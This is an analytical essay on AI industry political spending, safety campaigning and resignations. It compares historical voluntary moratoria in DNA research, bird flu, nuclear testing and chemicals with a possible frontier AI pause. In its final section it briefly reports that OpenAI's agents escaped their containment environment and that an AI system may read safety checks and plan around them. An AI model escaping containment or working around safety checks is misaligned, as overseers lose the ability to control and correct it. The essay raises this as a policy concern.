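The midterms tested Massie's claim, and the industry did badly. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side they backed lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. Across those 12 races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

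The figures combine two industries, and most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed were running in a good year for Democrats, so they are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. They are better evidence that the money can't reliably save a candidate, which may make legislators less afraid to vote against the industry. Even before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

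Companies also spent against each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group in the rival Public First network, which supports candidates who want safety rules. Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), though its funding means it isn't a neutral judge. But executives who want a law can evidently fund candidates who support it, as well as write essays about it.

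### What campaigners ask people to do

Signing a letter is the easiest thing to ask of people. A famous professor risks almost nothing by signing, and the 30,000 signatures on the 2023 pause letter did not stop any training run. Signing is riskier for people whose employers disagree, as it was for some employees who supported SB 1047. The governor learned something from their signatures that he could not have learned from the companies, but he vetoed the bill anyway.

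Testimony takes more preparation and leaves a public record, but it isn't binding. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In 2024 his company opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Executives who lobby without holding back their own models also invite mockery. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, published four days after the appeals of September 2026, complained that none of the executives had named a model that would arrive later as a result. Anthropic's delay in November partly answered that complaint, so some restraint may make an executive a more convincing lobbyist.

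A chief executive who promises to pause if rivals do gives up little until they agree, but campaigners have suffered to get such a promise. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies did. Trazzi ended his strike after a week because of his health, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after about a month. None of them got what he asked for at the time.

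Four months later, Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, which is close to Trazzi's request with one more condition. Nobody has shown that the strike influenced him. His statement has had no visible effect on DeepMind's work, because the other companies and countries haven't paused.

Employees give up the most when they resign. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and let former staff keep their shares. His refusal therefore helped make it safer for later employees to speak to legislators.

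On 8 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the newsletter Transformer quoted Bengio's advice in a headline: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". One researcher's departure hardly slows a company that can hire a replacement. If hundreds left together, the company would lose skills it couldn't quickly replace, and its claim to be the responsible one would be harder to believe. It would also lose the people most likely to support embedded evaluators or object to a rushed test. Coxon's warning was more credible because Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it in public. If Hubinger had already left, the company could have dismissed them both as disgruntled former employees.

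Holding back has so far caused slightly more delay than lobbying. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponed training run caused a delay of perhaps two or three days, while no law that executives or researchers have lobbied for has delayed a frontier model at all. Lobbying has done more to create rules that outlast a change of mind, with three state laws on disclosure. An executive can do both at once, since neither takes much time from the other. A researcher without control over a company has a harder choice, because if she leaves, she is freer to press for a law but can tell legislators much less about next year's models.

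## Voluntary moratoria in other fields and what followed them

Frontier AI companies have never paused together, so evidence about how a joint pause would go must come from other fields. Molecular biologists, flu researchers and nuclear powers have stopped dangerous work before any rule required it. Chemical manufacturers kept working but promised to do so more safely, which is closer to most of what AI companies have promised so far.

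### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. It might then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, another biologist, telephoned to object, and by the autumn Berg had postponed that step. His pause didn't stop anyone else. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put spliced DNA carrying antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy turned to Berg.

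In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The eleven signatories also planned for the work to resume. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

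Nobody inspected laboratories during the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he was already doing. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Universal compliance is hard to prove without inspections, but it is plausible because a biologist gained little from an experiment she couldn't publish.

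The moratorium held for seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told them about negligence suits and government regulators. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume without such detailed restrictions.

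The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the highest level, researchers would work behind air locks, shower on leaving, and use bacteria that could hardly grow outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

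The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter, which is about as long as New York's RAISE Act took. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in 1975, thought he couldn't wait any longer. The Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", he recalled (*A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*), and some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

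The guidelines weren't law, but the NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money. The agency still depended on scientists to report their own mistakes. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 with a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. When they discovered the error, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May and didn't mention the breach.

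Members of the Congress elected in 1976 introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, by Fredrickson's count. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of those who had first raised the alarm were trying to prevent the strictest provisions because new findings had convinced them that the work could be safe. After the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium, Harvard lobbied for federal rules that would override local ones, but it withdrew its support when an amendment softened the House bill (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*).

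None of the bills became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The voluntary pause led to a rule that most scientists had to follow, but a statute would have covered everyone, including private companies. In this case the gap did little harm because the danger turned out to be small. Federal officials later tried to regulate private laboratories through the existing powers of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration.

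The guidelines also proved hard to change, which shows that rules scientists largely write for themselves can be as difficult to update as a statute. Fredrickson thought they needed revising within six months, but the NIH hadn't included a procedure for this, and the revised version didn't take effect until January 1979.

Historians still argue about what Asilomar achieved. Luis Campos, who helped to organise a 50th-anniversary meeting, described three competing accounts, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*: the conference was a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist exercise that excluded the public. An anniversary essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society is close to the third, arguing that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The activist group Science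 for the People had made a similar complaint in an open letter to the conference. The moratorium's success doesn't answer this objection, which Sanders also makes to technology executives deciding everyone's future.

### Bird flu

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, so that governments and the public could discuss the risks. The signers included Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, whose teams had made versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets.

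Again there were no inspectors, but few laboratories could do such work safely, and the people who ran many of them had signed the moratorium. The pause lasted about a year, far longer than promised. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that colleagues in the United States, or with American funding, should wait until the government had set its conditions. The Department of Health and Human Services issued them the next month, in a framework for reviewing these experiments before funding them.

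In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the US government suspended new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH could identify the affected projects from its own grant records. It initially halted 21 and later let ten of them continue.

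The funding pause lasted 38 months, about three times as long as the voluntary one. In December 2017 the department replaced it with a new review process, which again covered only research the department funded. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding while officials wrote stricter rules. More than 13 years after the researchers' own moratorium, the government still controlled this work mainly through grants.

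### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban in Geneva, and all three had stopped by early November 1958. They signed no treaty and accepted no inspectors. Each relied on its own instruments, which detected large atmospheric explosions fairly well but could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes.

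Even a government that meant to comply had to decide what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American weapons scientists carried out a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, and decided that these did not count. AI companies would likewise have to decide whether small experiments counted during a pause.

The moratorium on nuclear testing held for almost three years, although it weakened. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, and promised only to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing international tensions and the French tests, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It exploded dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever detonated.

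The moratorium ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union openly left after preparing in secret, not because a government was caught testing a bomb secretly. The United States tested underground two weeks later but didn't resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In the game between two companies, a company that cheats loses its advantage when its rival discovers the cheating and resumes. But the Soviet Union had a head start when it left, because it could prepare without breaking its promise. An AI company could prepare during a pause in the same way.

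President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States ought "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union had offered two or three a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The binding treaty therefore covered less than the voluntary moratorium had, and the nuclear powers continued testing underground for decades.

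### Chemicals

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had fallen sharply during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies promised to improve, but not to stop making chemicals. Every member had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

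Each member assessed its own progress annually and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside verification required. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not yet expelled any company for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of penalties was partly due to antitrust law, which also limits the penalties AI companies could agree on.

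Andrew King and Michael Lenox, then at New York University, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

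King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Because large plants usually pollute more than small ones, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. Plants that emitted more than this got a worse score. They averaged the scores for each company and compared members' yearly improvement with non-members', allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was. They also ran a version that controlled for characteristics of each company that didn't change over time.

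King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and type of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them harder to tell from cleaner ones. The study measured toxic emissions, while the codes also covered other matters, such as emergency planning, and it could miss benefits that spread when non-members copied good practice. But reducing pollution was one of the programme's central promises, and they had data from before it began, so the result is good evidence against relying on codes that nobody enforces.

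Emissions fell across the industry anyway. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme, which outsiders verified. King later wrote that the changes seemed to have helped. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites newer research in which members were more likely than before to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

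In 1990, a year after the Responsible Care programme began, Congress ordered federal agencies to write binding rules on preventing chemical accidents. The agencies issued the main ones in 1992 and 1996. The programme didn't prevent this legislation, but there is little sign that it led to it.

### Fifty older mechanisms

A much larger collection of precedents seems more encouraging. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms of control, including Asilomar, juries, quarantine and the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line. They report that almost all of these began with one party acting alone.

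The researchers chose examples that illustrated principles they already favoured, such as independent checks and the power to stop, and ranked the examples by how familiar they thought each would be to a general reader. They then tagged each one with the questions or proposals in their paper that it illustrated. For instance, they tagged quarantine as an example of checking that can't keep up with events. They didn't record who had started each case or whether others had already agreed, so readers can't easily check the main finding.

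The finding is also weaker evidence about voluntary restraint than it first appears, because the "one party" was often a legislature. American carmakers must recall dangerous cars because Congress passed a law in 1966, and European shoppers can cancel an online purchase within 14 days because of an EU directive. These cases show that a rule can start small, but the law required companies to follow it.

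Even if all fifty had begun voluntarily, a list of survivors can't show what share of voluntary rules last, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know. The same 50 survivors could come from 60 voluntary rules, a success rate of 83 percent, or from 5,000, a rate of 1 percent. Some entries do describe failures, such as Arthur Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts, but these are failures of well-established mechanisms. Promises that nobody kept or copied rarely become famous enough for such a list.

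To estimate how often voluntary rules fail, a researcher would have to list them when they began and follow all of them, including those later forgotten. The moratoria on DNA research, bird flu research and nuclear testing can't be used to estimate a rate either, since people remember them partly because they led to something. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly call their own examples "purely illustrative".

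### Frontier AI beside the four cases

| Case | Actors | Stakes | Detecting a breach | Who controlled the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research field | Mainly scientific credit at first | Hard until someone published | Mostly the NIH in the United States |
| Bird flu | A few dozen researchers | Mainly scientific credit | Hard until someone published | Mostly governments |
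| Nuclear tests | Three governments, with France outside | Military advantage | Fairly easy in the atmosphere, hard underground | The same governments |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Large profits | Hard without outside checks, except for reported emissions | The companies |
| Frontier AI | A handful of American companies, plus Chinese rivals | Very large profits and military advantage | Data centres are visible, but their use is not | The companies and their investors |

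A voluntary pause in frontier AI looks most promising in how few actors would have to agree. The American companies have only a handful of leaders, whereas Berg had to persuade the whole field of recombinant DNA research. But only three governments took part in the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium, and it still collapsed, so a small number of participants isn't enough.

Commercial conditions are far less favourable to a pause in AI development than they were to the biologists' pause in 1974. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from The Information that Anthropic alone made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of those commitments last for years, so the company would have to keep paying for computers during a pause. Biologists who deferred experiments in 1974 risked losing discoveries to rivals, which mattered a great deal in a competitive field,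 but they had no comparable financial commitments.

Forbidden work is about as hard to detect in AI as it was in biology, and in one respect harder, because an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it to write software or to help build the next one. Biologists want to publish, and a forbidden experiment does little for their careers if it has to stay secret. Nuclear testing is a more useful precedent, because governments managed to ban the tests they could detect. A law on AI might likewise work best if it began with large data centres and left the harder cases until inspectors had better tools.

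Control of funding probably matters most. In both biological cases, a public funder could turn a voluntary pause into a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress. No equivalent body pays for frontier AI. Investors could attach conditions to their money, but they also compete with one another. The closest substitute may be control over the supply of advanced chips, which the American government already restricts. Using that control to slow American companies would require a political decision that the NIH never had to seek.

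The two calls for a pause also came from people in different positions. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare Asilomar with the work of the Future of Life Institute, which held its own invitation-only conference, published principles for AI and later called for a pause. They criticise the institute for repeating some of Asilomar's problems, including its reliance on experts. The institute's call also lacked one of Asilomar's main strengths, which was that Berg, Boyer and Cohen asked others to defer experiments they could have done themselves. Nobody who ran OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind signed the institute's 2023 letter.

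The comparison with biology fails most clearly on containment. Scientists could resume their research in 1975 because they had a credible way to keep organisms in the laboratory and could weaken them so that they would probably die outside it. AI companies have nothing as dependable. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that an AI system, unlike a bacterium, may be able to read a safety check and plan around it.

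During the DNA restrictions, new evidence made the research look safer, and politicians lost interest in regulating it. Evidence gathered during an AI pause might instead make the next models look more dangerous. Companies would then have no safe point at which to resume, and the pause would have to last much longer than seven months. Of the three moratoria, only the nuclear one faced a similar problem, but the governments that had stopped testing could also sign the treaty that followed. AI companies can't bind a rival that never joined their pause.
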